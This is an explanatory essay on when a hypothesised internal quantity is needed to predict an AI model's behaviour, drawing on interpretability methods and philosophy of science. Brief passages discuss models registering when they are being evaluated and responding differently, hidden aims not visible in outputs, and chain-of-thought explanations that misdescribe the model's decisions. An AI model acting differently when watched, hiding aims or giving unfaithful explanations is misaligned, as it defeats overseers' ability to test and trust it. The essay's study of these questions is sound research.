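# When is a hypothesised internal quantity needed to predict an AI model's behaviour?

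## What an internal quantity is, and what "needed" can mean

An internal quantity is a number or category that researchers propose exists inside an AI model and helps explain its outputs. For example, they may propose that a chatbot holds a degree of belief about a medical case, that it registers when a conversation is a test, or that a game-playing network keeps track of the board. The proposal may be wrong, and even if it is right, predicting the model's behaviour may not require the quantity.

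The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can study them from outside by supplying inputs and recording outputs. Studying the inside takes more computing power and more of the researchers' time. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold that this extra work is unavoidable for certain jobs, such as detecting a hidden aim that isn't apparent from the outputs and showing that a model lacks a capability. They leave open whether looking inside would still be necessary if other methods could guarantee a system's safety. Such claims are hard to assess because "needed" can mean five different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

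### From text to the next token

A language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Software first splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes between input and output are its activations, and they vary with the input. Training determines the model's weights, which then stay the same for every input.

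Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position in the text. Attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer, carry information between positions: a head computes how much weight to place on each earlier token and adds in a mixture of information from those tokens. A second block, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule is:

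vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + perceptron output

Since the layers only add to the vector, the final vector is the starting vector plus all their contributions, and researchers can examine the contributions one at a time. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

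Many recent models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes input for the tokens that follow, so it can affect the answer, but it does not necessarily describe how the model reached that answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites evidence that models' explanations sometimes systematically fail to describe what determined their decisions.

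### Reading activations and changing them

To find a quantity among the activations, researchers usually look for a direction, which is a fixed vector in the same space. They use how far an activation vector extends along that direction as a measure of how much of some concept is present. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose one has only two, (2, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives a reading of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. One common way to find a direction is to average the activations over examples that contain the concept and subtract the average over examples that lack it. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that learns from labelled examples to estimate a quantity from activations.

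Other tools alter the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction. Adding three times (0.6, 0.8) to the vector above gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading from 2 to 5. Ablation removes a direction or a whole component. Removing the direction from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is zero. To ablate an attention head, researchers typically set its output to zero or to its average. Patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) warns that setting activations to zero, adding noise to them and replacing them with values from other inputs are distinct operations and will pick out different components as important.

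### Four proposed quantities

Hypothesised internal quantities vary widely. A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly a model's responses treat a statement as true. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer it from outputs alone, without using activations. Awareness of being evaluated means that a model's computations distinguish tests from ordinary use and that its responses depend on this distinction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, look for it using a direction in activation space, computed from pairs of prompts in which one announces a real user and the other an AI evaluator.

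The "desperate" direction comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activations over stories about desperate characters and subtracted the average across different emotions. They do not claim that the model feels anything. Finally, a board position is a set of categories, one for each square. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a probe could recover the position from the activations of a network trained to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than by colour, as people naturally would.

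### Five claims under one word

Suppose a model answers questions about a painkiller with a daily limit of 4 grams, and adds a warning whenever the dose in the question is over the limit. Two components, P and Q, each compare the dose with the limit and output 1 if the dose is over it and 0 otherwise. The last stage prints the warning if either component outputs 1. A researcher tests the model on 200 questions, half of them with doses over the limit, finds P, labels its output "danger", and claims that the model's warnings need this quantity.

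The researcher may mean that the behaviour could not occur unless the information were encoded somehow. This is true, because the model warns on 100 questions and not on the other 100, so something in its activations must differ between the two groups. But this argument shows only that the information is encoded somewhere, in some form. It would hold equally well if P did not exist and the behaviour depended entirely on Q.

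The claim may instead be that reading the quantity improves forecasts. Added predictive value measures this improvement. It is how much the accuracy of the best predictor that lacks the reading rises when it is given the reading, tested on held-out cases, which were not used to build the predictor. Barez and colleagues propose a version for human forecasters, which is the probability that a person predicts the model's output correctly with an explanation minus the probability without one. A forecaster who cannot see the questions and always predicts a warning will be right on 100 of the 200. Given a reading of P, the same forecaster will be right on all 200. P adds nothing for a forecaster who sees the dose and knows the limit, because that person was already right on all 200.

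A reading can also forecast behaviour well without playing any part in producing it. If the last stage took its input from Q alone, P would still match the warnings perfectly, but changing P would do nothing. Barez and colleagues make this point about probes in general, since activations can hold information that no later computation uses. So the claim that changing the quantity changes the behaviour is a separate one. It holds in the model as first described, where setting P to 1 on a question about a safe dose makes the warning appear. Mueller and colleagues measure this kind of influence by the indirect effect, which is the value of some output measure in an ordinary run minus its value when the experimenter sets the component to something else. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the emotion study, describes how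 researchers used steering to test whether the "desperate" direction drives the behaviour or merely correlates with it. A quantity can also influence behaviour without forecasting it well. Heidari and colleagues found that readings along their evaluation direction hardly tracked which responses mentioned a test, although steering along it changed how openly the responses did so.

A stronger causal claim is that removing the quantity abolishes the behaviour. P fails this test, because when the researcher sets it to 0 on the 100 questions over the limit, Q still outputs 1 and every warning stays. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it, which for P is 1 − 100/100 = 0. If the researcher also holds Q at 0 throughout, ablating P removes all the warnings and the score becomes 1. Calling a quantity necessary therefore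 means little unless the researcher states what else was held fixed. For causal dependence, the philosopher David Lewis required both that the effect would occur if the cause did and that it would not occur if the cause did not. P meets only the first condition, so it is causally sufficient for the warning but not causally necessary.

Experimenters can test necessity and sufficiency separately, as researchers did in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) with models that take images as well as text. To test necessity, they replaced selected components and checked whether the model stopped giving its original answer. To test sufficiency, they took cases in which a grey image had led to a wrong answer, restored the components, and checked whether a correct answer came back. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) is rarely small, necessary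 and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

Finally, "needed" can mean that no rival quantity explains the evidence equally well. P fails this test too, because Q has the same value on every question and responds to intervention in the same way. The label "danger" also has a rival, "more than 4 grams", which agrees with it on all 200 questions. Telling the two labels apart would take a different sort of question, such as one about 3 grams for a small child. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a matter of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence determines a single answer. The paper separates identifiability from the choice between observing and intervening, since an experiment can be of the right kind for a causal claim and still be consistent with several explanations.

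A quantity that is necessary for a behaviour also influences that behaviour, because removing a quantity is one way of changing it. But a quantity can influence a behaviour without being necessary for it, as P shows, and a quantity that can be used to forecast a behaviour may neither influence it nor be necessary for it.

### Needed for which behaviour, against which rival, and how accurately

Each of these claims is incomplete as it stands. A claim that a quantity is needed for forecasting must specify a behaviour, a set of inputs, a class of predictors that don't use a reading of the quantity, and a required accuracy. The quantity is needed if the best of those predictors falls short of that accuracy but reaches it when given the reading.

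Whether a quantity is needed can depend on the inputs. On the 100 over-limit questions alone, a forecaster who always predicts a warning is never wrong, so reading P adds nothing. Philosophers have met the same dependence in deciding when a network represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) examines Harding's criteria, one of which is that the system uses the information in its activations to perform a particular task. Every attribution of representation is then relative to a task, and the paper objects that this makes the attributions much less general. For claims of need, that limit seems right, because a quantity that is indispensable for forecasting one behaviour may play no part in another.

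The choice of rival forecaster matters as much. P gave a 50-percentage-point advantage over a forecaster who could not see the questions and none over one who could read the dose. Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability results are not adequately compared with simpler alternatives, and they recommend random directions, individual neurons and supervised probes as baselines. The hypothesised quantity also needs limits because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single real number can encode arbitrary behaviour if nothing restricts the link between the number and the outputs. For example, one could write sixteen yes-or-no answers as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, then "predict" each answer by reading its digit. Smolin and Wilder therefore require, among other things, that the probability of a given choice move in one direction as the number rises.

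Whether P is needed also depends on how much accuracy is required. Suppose a forecaster reads doses in grams correctly but gets all 12 of the questions that count tablets wrong, scoring 188 out of 200, or 94%. P is then needed if the required accuracy is 99%, but not if it is 90%. The model doesn't determine which threshold is right, and Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds of this sort may lack theoretical grounding. A plain percentage is also a poor standard for rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in a thousand conversations, a forecaster who always predicts that it will not is right 99.9% of the time but misses every harmful case. Causal claims depend on the same three settings in another form: the inputs on which the experimenter ablates a component, the comparison (often random components of matched size), and the drop in performance that counts as losing the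 behaviour.

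## The argument that no internal quantity is ever needed

P, the component that outputs 1 when the dose is over the limit, was worth reading for one rival forecaster and worthless for another. If nothing limits what the rival may know or compute, a short argument leads to the conclusion that no internal quantity is ever needed, whatever the model and whatever the behaviour:

1. The input and the weights together fix the probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs.
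2. So there is a rule that goes straight from inputs to those probabilities and omits any internal quantity a researcher cares to name.
3. If a forecaster can omit a quantity and still predict just as well, the quantity isn't needed.

For the painkiller model, the rule is "warn if the dose is over 4 grams", which mentions neither P nor Q and gets all 200 questions right. For a large language model, the rule could be an enormous table with a row for every possible prompt. The table lists probabilities, which the model's computation fixes, so it still works even though a program may pick tokens at random.

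### The theoretician's dilemma

Psychologists had this argument long before language models existed. Behaviourists wanted to predict an animal's behaviour from conditions an experimenter can observe, and they disagreed about using inner states such as drives. B. F. Skinner described a causal chain from an observable event to an inner state to behaviour. He argued that if the event determines the state and the state determines the behaviour, the event determines the behaviour, so a psychologist can study that relation directly and avoid "many tiresome and exhausting digressions". Clark Hull, who used inner quantities himself, asked why anyone should write several equations where one would do.

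Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, quotes both men and turns their point into a dilemma about theoretical terms, words for things that nobody observes directly, such as "electron" or "drive". Suppose the purpose of these terms is to connect observations with one another. They are unnecessary if they fail to do this, and also if they succeed, because a law that links the observations directly could then replace them.

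Some theoretical terms are easy to replace. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is false of some heavy woods and of hollow iron spheres, and a better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so the quotient can replace the term. But most theoretical terms have no such definition. Scientists can list some symptoms of an electric field or a drive, but they can't say in observational words exactly when one is present. Extending the dilemma to these terms requires a general method of removing them, and logicians supplied two.

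### Craig's theorem and Ramsey sentences

William Craig's theorem, published in 1953, concerns a theory whose vocabulary divides into observational and theoretical terms. The consequences of the theory that contain only observational terms support every deduction from one observation to another that the full theory supports. If the theory together with observation O₁ implies observation O₂, then the theory alone implies "if O₁, then O₂", which is one of these consequences because it contains no theoretical terms.

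A set of axioms should come with a procedure for deciding whether a given sentence belongs to it, and this infinite collection may not have one. Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, explains a way round this. A program can list the consequences as F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. We then replace each F(n) with the same sentence written n + 1 times and joined by "and". To find out whether "A and A and A" is an axiom, we count the three repetitions, run the program as far as its third entry, F(2), and check whether that entry is A. Repeating a sentence adds nothing to its content, so the new axioms have exactly the same consequences as the original collection. Ketland notes that the same method would remove the mental states from a psychological theory.

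Frank Ramsey had proposed another method in 1929, which keeps a theory's structure but drops the names of its unobserved properties. Suppose that, according to a theory of the painkiller model, the model enters a danger state whenever the dose is over 4 grams, and prints a warning whenever it is in that state. The theory's Ramsey sentence is "There is some property X such that the model has X whenever the dose is over 4 grams, and prints a warning whenever it has X." A theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observational consequences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theoretical Terms in Science*, 2013). In this example, both imply that the model prints a warning for every dose over 4 grams.

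Hempel thought that this removed theoretical entities in name only, since the sentence still asserts that something with the right properties exists. Another objection, which goes back to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman in 1928, is that the sentence asserts almost nothing. As Raatikainen summarises it in *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*, if a theory is consistent and fits the observations, its Ramsey sentence is almost trivially true, provided the world contains enough things. In the painkiller example, the property of having received a dose over 4 grams already meets every condition the sentence places on X, even if the model contains nothing like P. Raatikainen regards the dispute over Newman's objection as unsettled, but on either view the Ramsey sentence does little to show that inner quantities are unnecessary, because it either keeps them under another description or makes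 no definite claim about the inside.

### Hull's habit strength

The effect of removing a term from a theory depends on what the term was for. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) argued in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* that psychologists were conflating two kinds of inner quantity. An intervening variable only abbreviates regularities among observed things, whereas a hypothetical construct refers to an unobserved entity or process. A hypothetical construct therefore has "surplus meaning", and a claim about it can be false even if all the regularities hold.

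Their main example is Hull's habit strength, which measures how firmly an animal has learned a response. Hull calculated it from the amount of reward (w), the delay before the reward (t), the time gap between stimulus and response (t′) and the number of rewarded trials (N):

habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

The other letters are constants that Hull fitted to experimental results, except e, the base of natural logarithms. When hunger and similar conditions are held steady, response strength is proportional to habit strength.

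If the equation is all there is to habit strength, then asking whether habit strength exists is just asking whether responses depend on the four measured quantities in the way the equation specifies. Suppose that for some rat the four factors come to 80, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Hull would multiply them all and report a habit strength of 21.6. Another psychologist could multiply the first two to get an inner variable of 40 and the last two to get another of 0.54, and would predict the same response, because 40 × 0.54 is also 21.6. MacCorquodale and Meehl give the last factor its own name, "cumulative reinforcement". They also move the third factor into the denominator, where it becomes e^(ut′), which few people would take for a state of the animal.

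They count 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables, one for each way to sort four factors into groups: 1 with all four together, 4 with three together and one apart, 3 with two pairs, 6 with one pair and two left single, and 1 with all four separate. No experiment on the rat's responses could favour one set over another, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

But if Hull also means that habit strength is some change in the rat's nervous system, the equation could fit every response even if that change never took place. MacCorquodale and Meehl compare this to the theory that a gas consists of small particles obeying the laws of mechanics. With some simplifying assumptions, one can derive from that theory the law that pressure times volume is constant at a given temperature, but one can't derive the existence of the particles from the law. MacCorquodale and Meehl also complain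 that writers switch from one sort of quantity to the other without saying so. For example, writers introduce libido as a name for a set of sexual needs, and a few pages later they describe it as flowing, being dammed up and turning into anxiety, although nobody believes that the nervous system contains pipes for it to flow through.

Research on AI models uses both intervening variables and hypothetical constructs. Smolin and Wilder infer a model's degree of belief from its outputs alone, and this degree of belief is an intervening variable as long as it only summarises the model's choices. A component P that supposedly compares the dose with the limit is a hypothetical construct, and someone who examines the model's internals may find no such component.

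The argument is right that intervening variables are dispensable, but they needn't be arbitrary. Physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits, the deflection of a needle or the hydrogen it releases from water, and these methods agree as a matter of fact, not by definition. In the same way, a single number that predicted a model's answers, bets and advice would reflect a real regularity, even if one could describe that regularity without the number. The argument establishes much less about hypothetical constructs, because being able to forecast behaviour without P is no evidence that P doesn't exist.

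### A rule that nobody can find

Because the weights are fixed, a rule that omits every internal quantity does exist, but the argument doesn't tell anyone what that rule is. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so nobody could write out a table of every prompt and its output. The only general way to fill in a row is to run the model or something equivalent to it. A forecaster who runs the painkiller model computes P and Q on the way to the answer, even if nobody looks at them.

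Craig's replacement theories have much the same faults. Hempel calls them "practically unmanageable", because the method produces infinitely many axioms even where a few would be enough. Ketland adds that the replacement depends on the original theory, which one needs to generate the list of consequences.

Real forecasters see a sample of behaviour and have to choose among the many rules that fit it. The rule that the model warns about doses over 4 grams fits all 200 painkiller questions. So does a list of the 100 questions that drew a warning, but a forecaster who uses the list will be wrong about the next overdose question that isn't on it.

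Edward Tolman, whose definition of an intervening variable MacCorquodale and Meehl adopted, defended such variables on practical grounds. He wrote that measuring how an animal behaves under every combination of conditions would be a "humanly endless task". MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that even a function of one variable has infinitely many values, and experimenters always test some of them and trust the rest. They were right, but they understated how much work a good decomposition can save. With ten levels of each of Hull's four conditions, there are 10,000 combinations. If the effects multiply as the equation specifies, about 40 measurements, ten for each condition, are enough to predict them all. The saving depends on the assumption that the effects multiply, which experimenters have to check on at least some combinations. Hull could have saved as much work without naming any of the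 factors, including "habit strength".

A measurement taken inside the system can help prediction because it adds evidence, which a new name does not. Suppose a forecaster has seen the painkiller model answer ten questions and doesn't know where the limit lies. They can read P on the eleventh question to determine whether a warning will follow. They wouldn't need the reading if they had seen ten thousand answers. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether an inner variable improves prediction. Sober (1998), in *Black box inference*, proposed a procedure for testing a model that has variables between cause and effect against one that has none, and applied it to an experiment on conditioning and to the question of whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. For AI models, the corresponding test measures how much the variable improves predictions by forecasters with limited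 data and computing power.

### Inference from incomplete evidence

Hempel rejected the dilemma he had formulated, arguing that theories have purposes besides deduction. They should also be economical, suggest new research, and support inductive inferences, in which the evidence makes a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. His example is a theory on which white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, burns the skin, and has an ignition temperature of 30°C. The theory also includes the claim that anything with this ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than that. Nobody can use this theory to deduce one observation from another, since all of it would be true if nothing were white phosphorus. Craig's method therefore leaves only empty logical truths. Yet a chemist who finds all five signs in a sample will reasonably conclude that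 it is white phosphorus and predict that it will catch fire in air above 30°C.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler illustrated the point with two small theories. In the first, everything with a hidden property T has the visible properties O₁ and O₂, while in the second, everything with T has O₁ but lacks O₂. Seeing O₁ would seem to give some reason to expect O₂ on the first theory and its absence on the second. But the theories' Ramsey sentences are both true by logic alone, because a property that nothing has satisfies either of them. The two sentences are therefore equivalent and cannot support opposite predictions.

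Critics found a fault in the reasoning from O₁ to T and on to O₂, which relies on two rules. The first is that evidence supports any hypothesis that implies it. The second is that evidence for a hypothesis also supports whatever the hypothesis implies. Together, these rules absurdly let any statement support any other. For example, "it is raining and the moon is made of cheese" implies that it is raining, so rain supports the whole statement. The statement also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so rain supports that too. Ilkka Niiniluoto, who surveyed the dispute in 1972, repaired the argument by dropping the intermediate step and asking directly whether T and O₁ together make O₂ probable. Other critics held that a theory from which no observation follows has no empirical content. Niiniluoto answered that a theory may support inductive predictions without supporting deductive ones,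 and Raatikainen judges the repaired argument basically correct.

Even so, the phosphorus argument doesn't apply to a forecaster who already has all the relevant frequencies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples are white phosphorus, and all 100 show the five signs and catch fire in warm air. Of the other 900, 10 show the signs and none catches fire. Then 100 of the 110 samples with the signs burn, about 91%, and a chemist with these counts can use that figure without mentioning phosphorus. The concept matters to a chemist who has never put such a sample in warm air but knows how phosphorus behaves. A complete table of a model's output probabilities would serve the same purpose as the counts. The phosphorus case shows that theoretical terms can be indispensable to people whose evidence is incomplete, which includes everyone who studies a large language model.

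### Opening the gearbox

So far the mechanism has stayed the same. Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* considers what happens when it changes. In its example, a box has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Data scientists record hundreds of thousands of crank and wheel movements, train a statistical model on 70% of them and find that it predicts the remaining 30% very precisely. The model contains no information about what is in the box, and boxes with three gears and five gears could produce identical data.

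Knowledge of the gears isn't needed while people turn the crank by hand. Wentworth grants that a statistical model can predict very well if it has plenty of data and neither the inputs nor the system changes. But the model has no data on what happens if somebody attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than any human could, or flips a previously untouched switch on the lid that disconnects the gears. A person who has seen the gears can work out what will happen in both cases.

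Economists faced the same problem with the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. In the 1970s, after central banks had begun to pursue more inflation and people had come to expect it, inflation and unemployment were both high for several years. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted the breakdown of the relation using models of how individuals form expectations and make decisions.

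A defender of the argument can reply that the switch is one more input, and that a rule which includes its position covers every case again. That is true of the gearbox, although somebody still has to throw the switch and collect the data, or else look inside. For interventions on an AI model, a defender who says this concedes that the rule needs an internal quantity. Setting P to 1 on a safe dose triggers a warning in the original painkiller model, but not in the version whose last stage takes its input from Q alone. Both versions follow the rule "warn if the dose is over 4 grams" on every question, so a forecaster could not work out which of them would respond from any amount of data on their ordinary behaviour. A rule that covers the intervention must therefore include the setting of P among its inputs. The forecaster can describe P in raw activations, without calling it "danger" or anything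 else, and whether such a label is right is a separate question.

The argument therefore shows that no internal quantity is strictly needed to predict an unaltered model's behaviour if the forecaster has unlimited data and computing power. But a forecaster with a few hundred examples may still need a measurement of an internal quantity to reach a given accuracy. Predicting how a model will behave after researchers ablate a component, steer along a direction or retrain the weights also requires some information about the mechanism, or data from models altered in the same way.

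## When the behaviour shows that some information must be encoded

A forecaster with a complete table of inputs and outputs can ignore a system's internals, but the system still has to compute each output from its input. Sometimes its success alone proves that it encodes certain information. For example, suppose a machine reads 0s and 1s, one at a time, and reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. A table of the right answers for inputs of length n has 2ⁿ rows, or 1,048,576 for n = 20. A machine with one stored bit can give the right answer for inputs of any length. The bit starts at 0 and flips at every 1, and the machine reports "odd" whenever the bit is 1.

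We can tell without inspecting its internals that a machine that can't look back at earlier symbols must store at least this much. If its internal state were the same after 1101, which has three 1s, as after 11, which has two, it would give the same report both times, and one of the reports would be wrong.

### Histories with different futures

In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a general theorem of this kind. Two histories are equivalent if the right answers after both are the same for every possible continuation. The smallest machine that always answers correctly has one internal state for each group of equivalent histories. The odd-count machine needs two states. A machine that reports whether the number of 1s is a multiple of three needs three, even though it only answers "yes" or "no". The answer is "no" after both 1 and 11, but adding another 1 leaves it at "no" in the first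 case and changes it to "yes" in the second, so the two histories need different states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) bases two tests of trained models on the theorem. One checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and the other checks whether it finds the continuations that distinguish different states.

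Applying this to language requires a probabilistic version. In computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, two histories belong to the same causal state if each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves that the causal state predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Any other summary of the past that predicts equally well must distinguish all the histories that causal states distinguish, though it may distinguish more. Causal states are therefore the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no predictive information, as *What Is a Macrostate?* explains.

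If a process with hidden states generates the data, an observer who knows its rules can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every token. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. They concern the source of the text, unlike the degrees of belief in a statement that Smolin and Wilder infer. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random digit comes next, but an observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the 0 was random or fixed.

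After either 01 or 10, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that treated 01 and 10 alike would predict the next token just as well, but would do worse on the one after it. Training a network to predict only the next token can therefore reward it for encoding information about the more distant future.

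### Looking for belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers encode belief states, using a process called Mess3. The process has three hidden states, each most likely to produce a different one of three tokens. The researchers trained a small transformer on strings from this process. For every possible input, they calculated the exact belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given that input. They then fitted a linear regression to predict these three probabilities from the 64 activations in the final layer. Since the probabilities sum to 1, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 the points form a fractal. The regression reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

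A regression on 64 activations might produce a pattern that the network doesn't encode. To test for this, Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs, and the regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the fractal appeared gradually during training.

In Mess3, belief states that are far apart also give different next-token probabilities, so the network might have encoded only those probabilities. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities, which makes it possible to test whether the network encodes more than those probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the true belief states, with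 an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.95. For distances between next-token probabilities, R² was only 0.31. The regression from activations to belief states failed on each layer alone, including the final one, and succeeded only when it received the activations of all layers together.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) used a more complicated source than earlier experiments, merging the outputs of five independent hidden processes into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. A joint summary of the five processes takes 242 numbers, but because the processes are independent, five separate summaries hold the same information in 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate summaries were no longer enough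 for the best possible prediction. Networks still used about ten dimensions early in training and added more only later. A network that predicts fairly well may therefore lack some of the information needed for the best possible prediction.

Some processes can be summarised in fewer dimensions with mathematics borrowed from quantum theory than with a list of ordinary probabilities. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) describes such processes and reports that networks of several architectures encoded the smaller summary.

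These sources are all artificial. Shai and colleagues expect belief states for natural language to have more dimensions than a model's activations, so a model could hold them only in compressed form. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. From one token to the next, the active direction stayed the same with a probability of 95% and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone.

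A linear probe on this second model predicted an ideal observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49. The probe's top choice was the active direction 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for the ideal observer, which used the writer model's exact probabilities. But the R² was still 0.41 on the same documents for another transformer, trained on text where the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the 0.49 therefore comes from recognising the current direction from recent words, and only a small part depends on having learned the ring.

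There is less evidence from models trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of one pretrained model that found a single group of features supported by both prediction and intervention. Intervention can fail even when a probe reads the belief state almost perfectly. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found that steering the original Mess3 network along the best-fitting probe's directions barely changed its output.

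### World models recovered from choices

A similar argument applies to systems that act. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the choices of a sufficiently general agent are enough to recover a world model. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences, with n greater than 1. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

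The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent may press a red button and then try to have the door open on at most k of its next ten pushes, or press a blue button and try to have it open on more than k. With k = 6, blue has a 65% chance of success and red 35%. With k = 7, red has a 62% chance and blue 38%. An ideal agent will switch from blue to red between 6 and 7, which places the door's probability near 0.7. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the chances are close, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on δ as well as on n. For a transition with probability p,

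|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for n = 51 and 0.05 for n = 201. Even an agent that fails often must reflect accurate probabilities if it meets the requirement for long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception, because a small absolute error can be large relative to a tiny probability.

The theorem also does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent is optimal, no procedure can put a useful bound on the transition probabilities from its choices. The theorem gives no useful bound either for an agent that does well on most goals and fails completely on others, which is a better description of most real systems. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely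 on some goals, yet a version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) handles uneven performance with a separate guarantee for each transition, based on the goals that depend on it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random or see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. But the goals must refer to the true states of the environment. If they refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent needn't reflect any of the transition probabilities.

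The theorem shows that an agent's policy, the rule that maps histories and goals to actions, encodes a world model. It holds for any architecture, including an enormous table with one action for each combination of history and goal. That table has no entry for the door's probability, 0.7, and does no planning, but a researcher can still work out the probability by comparing entries. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses a world model to plan.

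This result is still stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that, under the older proof, any deterministic policy counts as a model, even one that takes the same action in every state. The modern version in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) shows only that one can interpret a successful regulator as having a model.

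Suppose two buildings have identical-looking junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an agent reliably takes the best route in both without being told which building it is in, its memory at the junction must differ between them. For a perfect agent, no memory content that occurs at one junction can occur at the other. The required difference shrinks as performance gets worse. Recovering the environment's transition probabilities from memory also requires assuming that the memory contains enough information to predict how well the agent could do on a set of additional test goals.

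### Rereading instead of remembering

In Yamin and colleagues' theorem, "memory" can be any function of the history, including a complete copy of it. A transformer has nearly a complete copy, because its attention heads can attend to every earlier token in the context. It must still distinguish inputs with an odd count from those with an even count somewhere between input and output, but it doesn't need to carry a running bit from one symbol to the next.

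For example, a network could split eight symbols into four pairs and work out whether each pair contains an odd number of 1s. It could then combine the four results into two, and the two into one. This takes three rounds instead of eight, and 1,024 symbols would take ten. The network can reach the final answer without computing the answer for the first three symbols. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that transformers can reproduce any machine with finitely many states using far fewer layers than there are symbols, and found that ordinary training leads to such shortcuts. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a method for telling odd counts from even ones that needs the same number of layers however long the input is.

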